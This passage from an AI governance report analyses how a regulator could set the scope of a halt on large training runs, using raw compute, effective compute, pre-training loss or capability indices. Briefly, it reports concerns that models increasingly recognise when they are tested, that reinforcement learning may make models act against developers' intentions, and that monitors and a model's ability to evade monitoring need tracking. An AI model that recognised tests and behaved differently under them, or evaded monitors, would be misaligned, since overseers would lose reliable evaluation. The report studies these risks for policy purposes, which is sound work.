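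Multiplying the two factors gives a total factor of about 44, or 1.9 a year. That is well below every central estimate in the table, but a run of 10^26 FLOP is ten million times larger than the largest run in Patel and Han's experiment. Their benchmarks also had to be relatively easy, because models that small would fail almost every question on a hard test. Progress on simple multiple-choice questions may be a poor guide to skills that appear only in large models. The experiment also left out post-training and did not test whether synthetic data helps.

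Patel and Han expect the balance to change with size. A small model has little capacity, so junk in its training data hurts its performance significantly. A large model can learn from far more text, and filtering too hard would mean training it on the same pages dozens of times, which works less well than using a bigger, messier dataset. They also think better recipes mattered mainly because they made very large runs possible, by keeping training stable and fitting it into the available memory. Measurements of compute saved in small models capture little of this benefit.

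### Gains that depend on the size of the run

Some improvements cut the compute requirement by a much larger factor in large runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which the mixture-of-experts design cuts the requirement by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25 FLOP.

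In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reproduce the estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues that pre-training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the important innovations of the period, which together accounted for a factor of less than 10. Other innovations from the literature added less than another factor of 10. At small scale, they could explain a total gain of less than 100 times.

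Scaling experiments explained much of the rest. They compared the LSTM, an older design that processes text one step at a time, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The modern transformer was 6.3 times more efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP, so its advantage grew about fourfold as compute grew thirtyfold.

Ho explains that simply extrapolating that trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold. Nearly all of it comes from the move to transformers and the later discovery that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little data. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary by the paper's authors, attributes less than 10% of the total to innovations whose benefit does not depend on scale.

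The extrapolation spans five orders of magnitude, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP. They measured prediction error rather than useful skills, left out post-training, and did not directly test better data. A more careful calculation from the same work gives a yearly rate of 2.23 at 10^23 FLOP, far below Ho's guess of 10. The finding that some gains grow with scale seems solid, but how much they grow in frontier runs is still uncertain.

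Scale dependence is a problem for any rule that uses one yearly figure, because the runs near the lower edge are smaller than the trigger model. Suppose, for illustration, that a year of better methods makes runs of 10^26 FLOP ten times more efficient, and that this gain halves with every tenfold drop in size, to 5 at 10^25 and 2.5 at 10^24. A run of 10^25 FLOP would then be worth 5 × 10^25 FLOP by last year's standard, and matching last year's trigger model of 10^26 would take about 1.7 × 10^25. A regulator who used the frontier figure everywhere would wrongly expect 10^25 to be enough.

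The error grows each year. After two such years, the single rate gives an estimate of 10^24 FLOP, but the real requirement is about 5.6 × 10^24. A lower edge based on the single rate would therefore be more than five times too low and would stop many harmless runs.

Better data could have the opposite effect. If Patel and Han are right that careful filtering helps small models most, the requirement near the lower edge might fall faster than the frontier figure suggests, and the edge would be too high. Nobody has measured how the two effects balance in runs of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP. Ho, Denain and colleagues assumed the rate is the same at every scale because they lacked the data to test it, and they warn that this may be wrong.

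Even a developer's internal figures can overstate the gain from better methods. Davidson guesses that AI companies take their newest model and ask how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match it. In one of Davidson's examples, a 2026 model takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train and the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26, so the gain is about 3.3. But part of that gain exists only because the 2026 run was larger. If the company instead used its 2026 methods at the 2025 size of 10^25 FLOP, the 2025 methods might need 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, and the gain would be 2.5.

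Davidson suspects that rumours of efficiency gains of 10 times a year are based on the calculation that gives the higher figure. For a halt, it would be better to compare old and new methods in runs near the lower edge of the halt's range, where the rule has to separate dangerous runs from harmless ones.

### AI that speeds up AI research

All these estimates measure past rates, and the rate may be rising because AI systems now do much of the work of improving AI. The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent about eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

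Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With every developer's models included, the figure is 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up at Anthropic were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

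METR's figure could have a large effect on g, although it is not an estimate of g. A capability index rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so doubling the speed of progress squares g. If g was 3 and efficiency gains now arrive twice as fast, one year brings two years' worth of gains, and g becomes 9. A g of 10 would become 100. With a speed-up of 1.3, a g of 3 would rise only to about 4.

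Those calculations assume that efficiency gains accelerated as much as the index did, but the index also rises when a company uses more training compute. If Anthropic's compute kept growing at its old pace, efficiency must have improved more than twice as fast as before for the index's growth rate to double. If compute growth also accelerated, efficiency gains may have accelerated by less.

Outsiders cannot settle this question, because Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. It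 reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the question either.

The share of the acceleration that comes from AI is even more uncertain. Bot Mutiny reports METR's guess that AI accounts for most of it, perhaps 80%, although other factors probably contributed to the jump in late 2025. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

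Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets the assessment as showing no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration of AI R&D, though compute may turn out to be one. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the improvements that matter most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. A halt on large runs would make those improvements harder to discover, but it would not switch off the models that already help with research.

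## Drawing the band in effective compute

The efficiency rate g is an average for the whole field, so it cannot separate two developers who train runs of the same size in the same month with different methods. Effective compute is an attempt to do that. It multiplies a run's raw compute by the efficiency of the developer's method:

E = C × A

A run's effective compute is E = A × C, where C is the run's compute in FLOP and A is how many times as much compute a chosen reference method would need for the same result. If a developer uses 10^25 FLOP and the reference method would have needed 4 × 10^25, then A is 4 and E is 4 × 10^25.

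The halt then covers every run with

E ≥ E*/k

where E* is the trigger model's effective compute and k is the margin. In raw FLOP, the same condition is

C ≥ (C*/k) × (A*/A)

where A* is the efficiency of the trigger model's method. Each developer therefore has its own lower edge. If its method is twice as efficient as the trigger model's, its edge is half as high, and the edge keeps falling as its methods improve, without anyone amending the rule.

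### Measuring A with small models

Training a frontier model twice to compare two methods would cost far too much, so the assessor has to compare them on small models. The assessor trains a series of small models with the reference method, each with more compute than the last, and records their loss (prediction error). The assessor repeats this with the developer's method and the same test text, then fits a curve to each series. A is the ratio of the compute the two methods need to reach the same loss, according to these curves.

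Such curves usually have the form

loss = L + a × C^(−b)

L is the error that no amount of compute would remove, a sets the height of the curve, and b sets how steeply it falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that L is 1.7 and b is 0.15 for both methods, and the test runs give these losses:

| Compute of test run | Reference method | Developer's method |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP | 3.60 | 3.24 |
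| 10^19 FLOP | 3.05 | 2.79 |
| 10^20 FLOP | 2.65 | 2.47 |

The developer's method reaches a loss of 2.79 with 10^19 FLOP. On the reference curve, that loss takes 4 × 10^19 FLOP, so A is 4.

Small errors in loss change A a lot, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. A would have been about 5.5 if the developer's model had scored 2.74 instead of 2.79, a difference of less than 2%, and 3 if it had scored 2.84.

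Now suppose that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP triggers a halt, that its A is 2, and that k is also 2. E* is 2 × 10^26, so the halt covers every run with an effective compute of 10^26 or more. Three other developers have runs in progress:

| Run | C | A | E | Developer's own edge in raw FLOP | Halted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 × 10^25 | 4 | 2 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Q | 5 × 10^25 | 1 | 5 × 10^25 | 10^26 | No |
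| R | 1.5 × 10^26 | 0.6 | 9 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^26 | No |

A band in raw FLOP with the same k would have stopped all three. A band in effective compute can separate P from Q, but a band in raw FLOP cannot, whatever the value of k.

The result for run R is less comfortable, because the run is allowed to continue despite using more raw compute than the trigger model. If its developer switches to better data halfway through, A rises and the run may end up inside the band. A cautious rule would also halt every run that uses at least as much raw compute as the trigger model, whatever its A.

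Effective compute could also allow a smaller margin, but only if assessors can measure A fairly precisely. The illustrative k of 23 for a raw band included a factor of 3 for differences in efficiency. Measuring A removes that factor but adds measurement error. If A and A* could each be wrong by a factor of 1.35, the combined error is a factor of about 1.8, and k falls to about 14 (1.9 × 1.8 × 4). If each could be wrong by a factor of 1.7, k is back at about 23.

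### What Anthropic and OpenAI did with the measure

Both companies once used effective compute to decide when to test their own models. In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during training, and also every three months. It defined effective compute as roughly the compute that training would have needed without improvements in pre-training or fine-tuning techniques, and planned to track it with measures such as loss on a test set.

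Anthropic also wanted a sixfold safety buffer between the warning signs and the danger. If the danger began at an effective compute of 6 × 10^25, the tests should start to show warning signs at 10^25. A model that passed just below that point would face its next test just below 4 × 10^25, before it reached the dangerous level.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set a shorter interval, with tests at any ">2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough". OpenAI did not define effective compute. Listing breakthroughs separately suggests that the company had no precise measure in mind, since a breakthrough in efficiency would itself raise effective compute.

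Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defined effective compute more exactly. A K-fold increase meant that a pre-trained model had improved on relevant tasks as much as the baseline model would have with K times the training compute. Anthropic planned to measure this on a weighted mix of datasets in fields such as coding and science, but called the method an open research question. It had no way to convert fine-tuning and better prompting into effective compute, so it measured those by time, with a new assessment after six months of accumulated improvements.

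That version also contains the closest precedent for a scale-wide halt. If a model needed stricter security than Anthropic could provide, even with interim measures, the company would not train other models with "comparable or greater capabilities", which it defined as at least 1x that model's effective compute. In this report's notation, the rule is E ≥ E* with k = 1.

The rule covered only Anthropic's own models, though. Anthropic would let a run begin, monitor it during pre-training and pause it once it caught up with the restricted model, rather than stop it at the outset. A k of 1 is also safer inside one company because the company can measure both models with the same tools on the same data.

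Neither company's later policy defines a testing interval in effective compute. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or when it finds that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

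In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the three-month interval to six months because, it said, frequent testing left its teams too little time to test thoroughly. It said it dropped the sixfold buffer because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. Anthropic removed the fourfold interval when it rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, without giving a specific reason in the changelog. Elsewhere in the policy, it says that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold. It still uses the arithmetic of effective compute to describe progress, counting three times the compute and three times the efficiency as a ninefold "effective scaleup".

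OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties testing to releases and jumps in capability, covering every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, agentic systems that substantially advance the frontier, and smaller updates or distilled models with unexpectedly large gains. The old twofold interval does not appear in the change log. A likely reason for dropping it is that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before, as OpenAI explains in the introduction.

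OpenAI uses legal compute thresholds in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, but its Preparedness Framework does not depend on them. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model, citing internal evaluations and expert assessments (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

Two companies with full access to their own methods stopped relying on effective compute, which should concern anyone who wants a regulator to use it from outside. But the companies were deciding when to test models they already had, and they could replace the measure with more tests and judgement. A regulator enforcing a halt has to sort training runs before their models exist, so it can't test those models instead.

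### Heim's doubts

The first version of Heim and Koessler's paper, which Heim wrote alone in April 2024, includes a list of doubts about effective compute as a regulatory measure:

- Somebody has to choose a performance metric. Test loss may not reflect real abilities, while practical benchmarks can jump unpredictably.
- Cheap post-training can improve a model a good deal, so the result depends on when the measurement takes place.
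- Few researchers have studied algorithmic efficiency, and their estimates vary widely.
- The measure combines compute and capability, so people may mistake it for a complete measure of risk and neglect further tests.
- Regulating a constant level of capability may be the wrong aim, because society may become better at coping with that level.
- Effective compute is harder to measure and verify than raw compute, and the measurement comes after training.
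- Publishing the figures could expose a company's algorithmic progress and intensify competition.

Heim thought companies could use effective compute internally, but that regulators should set thresholds in raw compute and review them regularly. In the later version, Heim and Koessler rated effective compute above raw compute as an indicator of risk and expected it to need fewer updates, but rated it lower for ease of measurement, resistance to evasion and outside verification. They called it "highly promising" but advised regulators not to use it yet.

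Some of these doubts matter less for a halt. Society may well adapt to a capability over the years, but a halt responds to a newly discovered danger and is meant to keep others from reaching the same level in the meantime. The wide range of published efficiency estimates also matters less. Those estimates are attempts to reconstruct years of progress across the industry from incomplete records, whereas measuring A means comparing two known methods in a controlled experiment.

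A developer can also partly solve the timing problem by training the small models before the large run starts and multiplying A by the planned compute. The result is a forecast, as is any judgement that an unfinished run is "comparable".

Post-training is a more serious gap. If two developers' base models have the same loss, A would be the same for both, even if their reinforcement learning were very different.

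### Choosing the reference and the test text

The condition in raw FLOP depends only on the ratio A*/A, so the choice of reference method matters only if it changes that ratio. If a different reference doubles both A* and A, the edges of the band stay the same for every developer.

This cancellation fails if the curves have different slopes. Suppose b is 0.15 for one candidate reference and 0.10 for another. Cutting compute tenfold raises the removable part of the loss by 41% with the first reference but only 26% with the second. With the first, a 4.6-fold cut is enough to cause a 26% rise. A k of 10 would therefore give a much narrower band when measured against the second reference than against the first.

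A regulator can deal with this by fixing the reference and k together, before any model triggers a halt. The reference should be a recent method with public code and data, such as OLMo-2, the newest recipe in Patel and Han's experiments. A much older method would need so much compute to match a frontier model that A would be mostly extrapolated.

The test text is harder to choose, because a developer's advantage depends on the subject. Suppose a developer has an A of 4 on general web text but 10 on biology papers, because its biology data is unusually good. Its planned run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 8 × 10^25 when measured on web text and 2 × 10^26 when measured on biology papers. If the edge of the band is at 10^26, the run has to stop only if biology papers are the test text.

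Anthropic's plan to use datasets relevant to its risk thresholds seems right. The regulator should measure A on biology if the halt is over biological weapons, and on code and security if it is over cyberattacks. It would need to prepare several test sets in advance and keep them secret so that developers couldn't train on them. Even then, how well a model predicts biology papers may not show how much it could help someone make a weapon.

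### The step from small runs to large ones

In the worked example, the two methods had equally steep curves, so the ratio A was 4 at every size. Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of LSTMs and transformers shows that A can grow considerably with scale.

Even a slight difference in slope can make the value of A from small runs misleading at larger scale. If b is 0.17 for the developer's method and 0.15 for the reference, and A is 4 at 10^19 FLOP, then A is 25 at 10^25. An assessor who used the small-run figure would put a run of 10^25 FLOP at an effective compute of 4 × 10^25 and let it continue. The correct figure would be 2.5 × 10^26, which is higher than the trigger model's effective compute in the example.

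The small runs might not reveal the problem. A would rise from 2.9 at 10^18 FLOP to 4 at 10^19 and 5.4 at 10^20, but misreading the loss by 0.05 would cause an error about as large as each of those steps.

Larger test runs would reduce the error. At the chip prices that Heim and Koessler used in 2024, a run of 10^23 FLOP would cost about $70,000, which is trivial for a frontier developer. In this example, A would be about 14 at that size, so the remaining error at 10^25 would be a factor of 1.8 instead of 6. A regulator could cover that with a larger k. If a method's advantage appears only in very large runs, the regulator would have to accept a larger error, because no affordable test would reveal the advantage in advance.

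### Letting an inspector see the methods

An outsider can estimate C from the number of chips and how long they run, but can't infer A from anything about the chips. To measure A, someone has to see the developer's code and data, or at least run them, and developers regard both as trade secrets.

An inspector could do this confidentially by running the comparison on the developer's premises, with the method the developer provides there, and taking away only the result. Anyone who knows a developer's personal edge in raw FLOP can work out its A, so the inspector should tell the edge only to the developer and tell everyone else only whether each run may continue. The shared auditor that Alaga and Schuett favour would be a natural choice.

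Companies already allow outsiders some access of this kind, as Anthropic did for METR's assessment. Under its current policy, Anthropic gives outside reviewers nearly unredacted risk reports in some circumstances. The reviewers must not disclose confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size, and must not have a financial interest in the company.

However, these reviewers mainly assess Anthropic's written reasoning, and Anthropic selects them with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. An inspector for a halt would have to run experiments and answer to someone other than the developer.

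The developer would also have a reason to cheat. A low A means a higher edge, so the developer could give the inspector an outdated method and save its best one for the real run. Once the run is under way, the inspector can check for this by comparing the run's loss with what the test curve predicts for the compute used so far. If the loss is clearly lower than predicted, the developer has withheld a better method. This check works only if the inspector has continuing access to the run.

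If a developer refuses inspection, the regulator could by default assign it the highest A it has found anywhere. In the earlier example, that would be 4, which would put the developer's edge at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Run Q's developer would then have a strong reason to allow inspection, because proving an A of 1 would raise its edge to 10^26 FLOP. Developers could use inspection to get a run released, or accept the lower limit if they valued secrecy more. This wouldn't work for runs kept secret from the regulator.

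### One factor for the whole industry

A regulator could avoid inspections and protect trade secrets by giving every developer the same A. But on the day of the trigger, A would equal A*, so the two would cancel and the rule would again be C ≥ C*/k, which treats runs P and Q the same. A common factor would become useful only later, to lower the edge for everyone as methods improve.

Broad efficiency classes would be a reasonable compromise. The inspector could assign each developer an A of 1, 2, 4 or 8, rounding up when in doubt. The class would reveal less than an exact figure, which would be of little use anyway with measurement errors of a third or more. Rounding up could at worst halve the edge of a developer's band, so some harmless runs would stop, but P and Q would still be in different classes.

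## Using pre-training loss or capability scores instead of compute

An inspector measures A to learn how much a developer gets out of each FLOP. A rule could skip that step and define comparable scale by what the training produces. One candidate is pre-training loss, the base model's prediction error. The halt would then cover every run on course to match or beat the loss of the trigger model's base model, however much compute the run uses. More compute, better data and better methods all lower the loss, so the rule would not need a yearly efficiency rate. The other candidate is a capability index, which combines a finished model's scores on many benchmarks into one number.

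In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus. Tenobrus is unsure that loss is exactly the right measure for pacing AI, but thinks it is much better than compute alone, because a large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

### What loss measures

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the words so far and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next. With invented probabilities:

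| Next token | Probability the model gave it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| really | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| like | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| chocolate | 0.1 | 2.30 |

The average is 1.54. A better model that gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.2 would average 1.30.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which is why some people call the loss log-perplexity. Here the perplexity is about 4.6, so the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 4.6 equally likely tokens.

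Loss is attractive for a halt because developers can forecast it by extrapolating from small test runs. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) used small runs to predict the loss of runs that took over 300 times as much compute. The paper describes this practice as common and gives GPT-4 as one example. A developer could submit a forecast before a run starts, and an inspector could compare it with the measured loss as training goes on. This comparison could show mid-run that a method is working better than expected, which a compute count cannot do.

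The forecast is useful only if loss predicts capability. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that base models with equal loss performed similarly on a range of tasks, even when they differed in size and amount of training data. Some abilities appeared only once the loss fell below a certain level. However, these models shared a text corpus and a method of splitting text into tokens, which rival developers' models do not.

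### OpenAI's curve and the proposed limits

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use loss as a common measure. He thinks the methods used to build AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from the much simpler process of training a compressor on a huge body of data. Prediction and compression are equivalent because a good predictor can store likely text in very few bits. Dividing the loss by the natural logarithm of 2 gives bits per token.

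Pachocki also published OpenAI's loss figures. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the company has tracked loss privately since at least 2019. Since GPT-3.5, it has measured loss on internal code kept out of the training data. Loss was about 0.99 (1.43 bits per token) for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. It fell below 0.8 in 2026, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76 (1.10 bits per token).

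*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. He does not know what those capabilities will be and says developers may not be testing for them. He also expects the main ways of checking whether a model is aligned to get worse, partly because models will more often recognise that they are being tested.

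He therefore proposes a series of common limits based on loss and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

Eight days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. In a commentary on the essay, Downes (2026) picks out two principles: limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people should evolve, and developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each capability threshold. Downes thinks this amounts to having no limits. The Rupture Brief points out that neither OpenAI essay provides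 for checks by outsiders.

Pachocki would set a limit in advance, and it would bind whether or not any model had failed a test. In a scale-wide halt, the trigger model's loss would become the limit. That changes the importance of the four difficulties that Pachocki himself names, as Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) list them in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*:

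- Loss is hard to compare across developers.
- It is detached from evaluations that anyone could act on.
- It leaves out advances made outside pre-training.
- Nobody knows its floor, the lowest loss that any model could reach.

A loss limit chosen in advance has a serious problem, which is that it isn't tied to evaluations. When OpenAI published its curve, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A limit of 0.70 is therefore a guess. A limit set by a halt involves less guesswork, because the failed test links a known danger to a known loss. The same capability might still have appeared at a somewhat higher loss, which is one reason to add a margin.

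That margin is hard to set because the floor is unknown. Suppose the loss curve is the same as for effective compute, with b = 0.15, and the trigger model has a loss of 0.76. A regulator wants to include runs that use the same method and a tenth of the compute, which is equivalent to k = 10. The removable part of the loss, the part above the floor L, is 41% larger for such a run than for the trigger model. If L is 0.50, the halt has to cover every run with a forecast loss of 0.87 or less, which reaches back almost to GPT-4.5, from February 2025. If L is 0.70, the cutoff is 0.785, and the only OpenAI models within it are from 2026.

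The trigger model's developer can largely avoid this guess. It has the losses of its small test runs and of the finished model, and a run with a tenth of the compute lies between them. A curve fitted to those losses should therefore estimate that run's loss well, whatever the true floor is. Pachocki's limits lie beyond the best model yet trained, where the floor matters much more.

### Why loss fell faster in 2026

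Two days after Pachocki's post, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fits two straight lines to OpenAI's 13 data points. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's newest internal model.

Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months if the faster rate holds, but nearly three years at the old rate. A limit at the top of Pachocki's window could therefore start to bind in 2027 or not until about 2029.

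The steep line may overstate the underlying rate of improvement, because OpenAI's pre-training had stalled and may have been catching up. Mowshowitz notes that the curve is nearly flat between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. The exception is GPT-4.5, an unusually large model. The later GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, so part of the fall in 2026 returned OpenAI's regular releases to a level it had already reached once. The average fall from GPT-4's 0.91 in March 2023 to 0.76 by November 2026 is about 0.04 a year, which is nearly twice METR's slope for the early period but only a quarter of its slope for the recent one.

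The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If OpenAI has found better methods, or AI is speeding up its research, the steep line could continue. If OpenAI has mainly returned to larger pre-training runs after concentrating on reasoning, the line should flatten once the company has caught up. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP, which would help show which explanation is right. That plot would also show a regulator how much compute each level of loss has required.

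Some of the curve's shape may come from how OpenAI measured it. GPT-4o uses a different tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that the figures may not correct for the change. If the newer tokenizer splits code into fewer pieces, each piece is harder to predict, and an uncorrected curve would hide real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but considers possible. OpenAI also admits that its set of held-out code is small.

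Ord also objects that newer models train on more code, so a test on code makes them look better than they are. There is some evidence against this. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured open models' losses on code, web pages and a miscellaneous collection, and the three sets of results correlated strongly. OpenAI's models could differ from open ones in this respect.

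In early 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that AI laws relied on the assumption that bigger pre-training runs would produce more capable models, just as companies were turning to reasoning instead. OpenAI's figures suggest that he was right about the years before 2026, although pre-training has since started to improve again.

### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

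Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published the company's own loss curve, which also falls over time, and called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

Pre-training loss does not account for reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) and 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) give the same scores for four models. The research group Epoch AI maintains a public index on a similar scale, and the scores in its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* provide a check.

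| Model | Pre-training loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores about 15 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 and scores about 10 points less. Epoch AI's error ranges for GPT-4.5 (131 to 139) and o3 (144 to 149) do not overlap, so the difference is probably real. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but they score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index.

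The gap is even wider over a longer period. Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at 126 and GPT-5.2 at 152, although OpenAI's loss hardly changed between those two models. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. A regulator who tracked only loss would have missed that acceleration and seen a different one two years later.

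凤凰网 concludes that a limit on loss would stop GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. That order may be reasonable. The loss is measured on the base model, and OpenAI could have given GPT-4.5's base model the kind of reinforcement learning that produced o3. The result might well have been stronger than o3, so if o3 were the trigger model, there would be good reason to halt a run like GPT-4.5.

GPT-4o is the harder case because its base model is almost as good as o3's. A developer who already had such a model could reach o3's level without any new pre-training, and a halt on pre-training runs would not prevent that, wherever the regulator set the cutoff. Loss seems to measure a base model's potential, so a rule based on it has to be combined with a limit on what developers do after pre-training. Ivanov estimates that, among open reasoning models, capability at a fixed loss has risen about half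 as fast as the capability of the best open models.

Kaplan also objects that a developer can game the number, making its loss look worse at little cost without making the model any weaker.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that if developers agreed to cap only pre-training, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning. He thinks this may be the more dangerous path because it may make a model more likely to act against its developer's intentions. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to oaoage, Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary and circumstantial. It is still a good reason not to halt pre-training while leaving later training unrestricted.

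Kaplan would keep loss as a measure and also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He suggests combining these measures with a proposal by Dario Amodei. Under that proposal, for some time after training a new model, a developer would not build stronger AI with internal models that advance the frontier. Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others, and to keep working with outside evaluators who audit developers.

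Anthropic had already published related figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, covering how much of its research AI performs, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides its compute. These measures could help decide when to call a halt or how long it should last. But they describe a company, and a regulator can't use most of them to determine which of two training runs is closer to the trigger model. Of the measures Kaplan added, only overall capability allows that comparison directly.

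### Making losses comparable

OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, with their own tokenizers. oaoage reports that Kaplan therefore thinks only the slopes of the two curves can be compared, not the loss values.

Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Once a model has seen the first part of a word, the rest is usually easy to guess, so the extra tokens lower the average loss per token. Anthropic's models would therefore seem closer to any fixed loss limit than equally good models from OpenAI.

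Suppose that two models are equally good at predicting a passage of 1,000 characters and that each has a total loss of 190 on it:

| | Developer X | Developer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the passage | 250 | 320 |
| Loss per token | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Loss per character | 0.19 | 0.19 |

With a loss limit of 0.70 per token, Y would have to stop and X could continue. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead removes the difference, because the character count is the same for both developers.

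Slopes need the same correction. If both developers improve by 10%, X's loss per token falls by 0.076 and Y's by 0.059. Comparing percentage changes would be safer, but even those could differ if one company's code is more repetitive than the other's.

Loss per character is not comparable when the test texts differ, since a file full of standard phrases is easier to predict than a tightly written one. Developers would also have to use the same text, and none of their models can have trained on it. Ivanov's study shows that this is feasible for open models. He measured tokenizer-independent loss for 19 models, ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, on nine datasets that all date from after the models' training data ended.

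For closed models, a third party would have to hold the text and run the test on each developer's premises. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could make a shared dataset "pretty easily". The third party would need to replace the text regularly, because newer models train on newer data that might include it. Each time, it could measure the trigger model again on the new text and reset the limit to match. If an agreement set the limit as a fixed number, such as 0.70, that number would no longer be meaningful once the text changed.

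A developer planning a run could measure the loss of its small test models on the shared text and use the results to forecast the loss of the planned run. As with effective compute, the subject of the text should match the danger that triggered the halt.

### The AI Futures Project's verdict

Larsen, Lifland and Westover work at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. They assessed a simple version of Pachocki's idea, in which nobody trains a model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They conclude that it would be good, but not as good as other pacing proposals, and that limits on loss could be part of the best arrangement.

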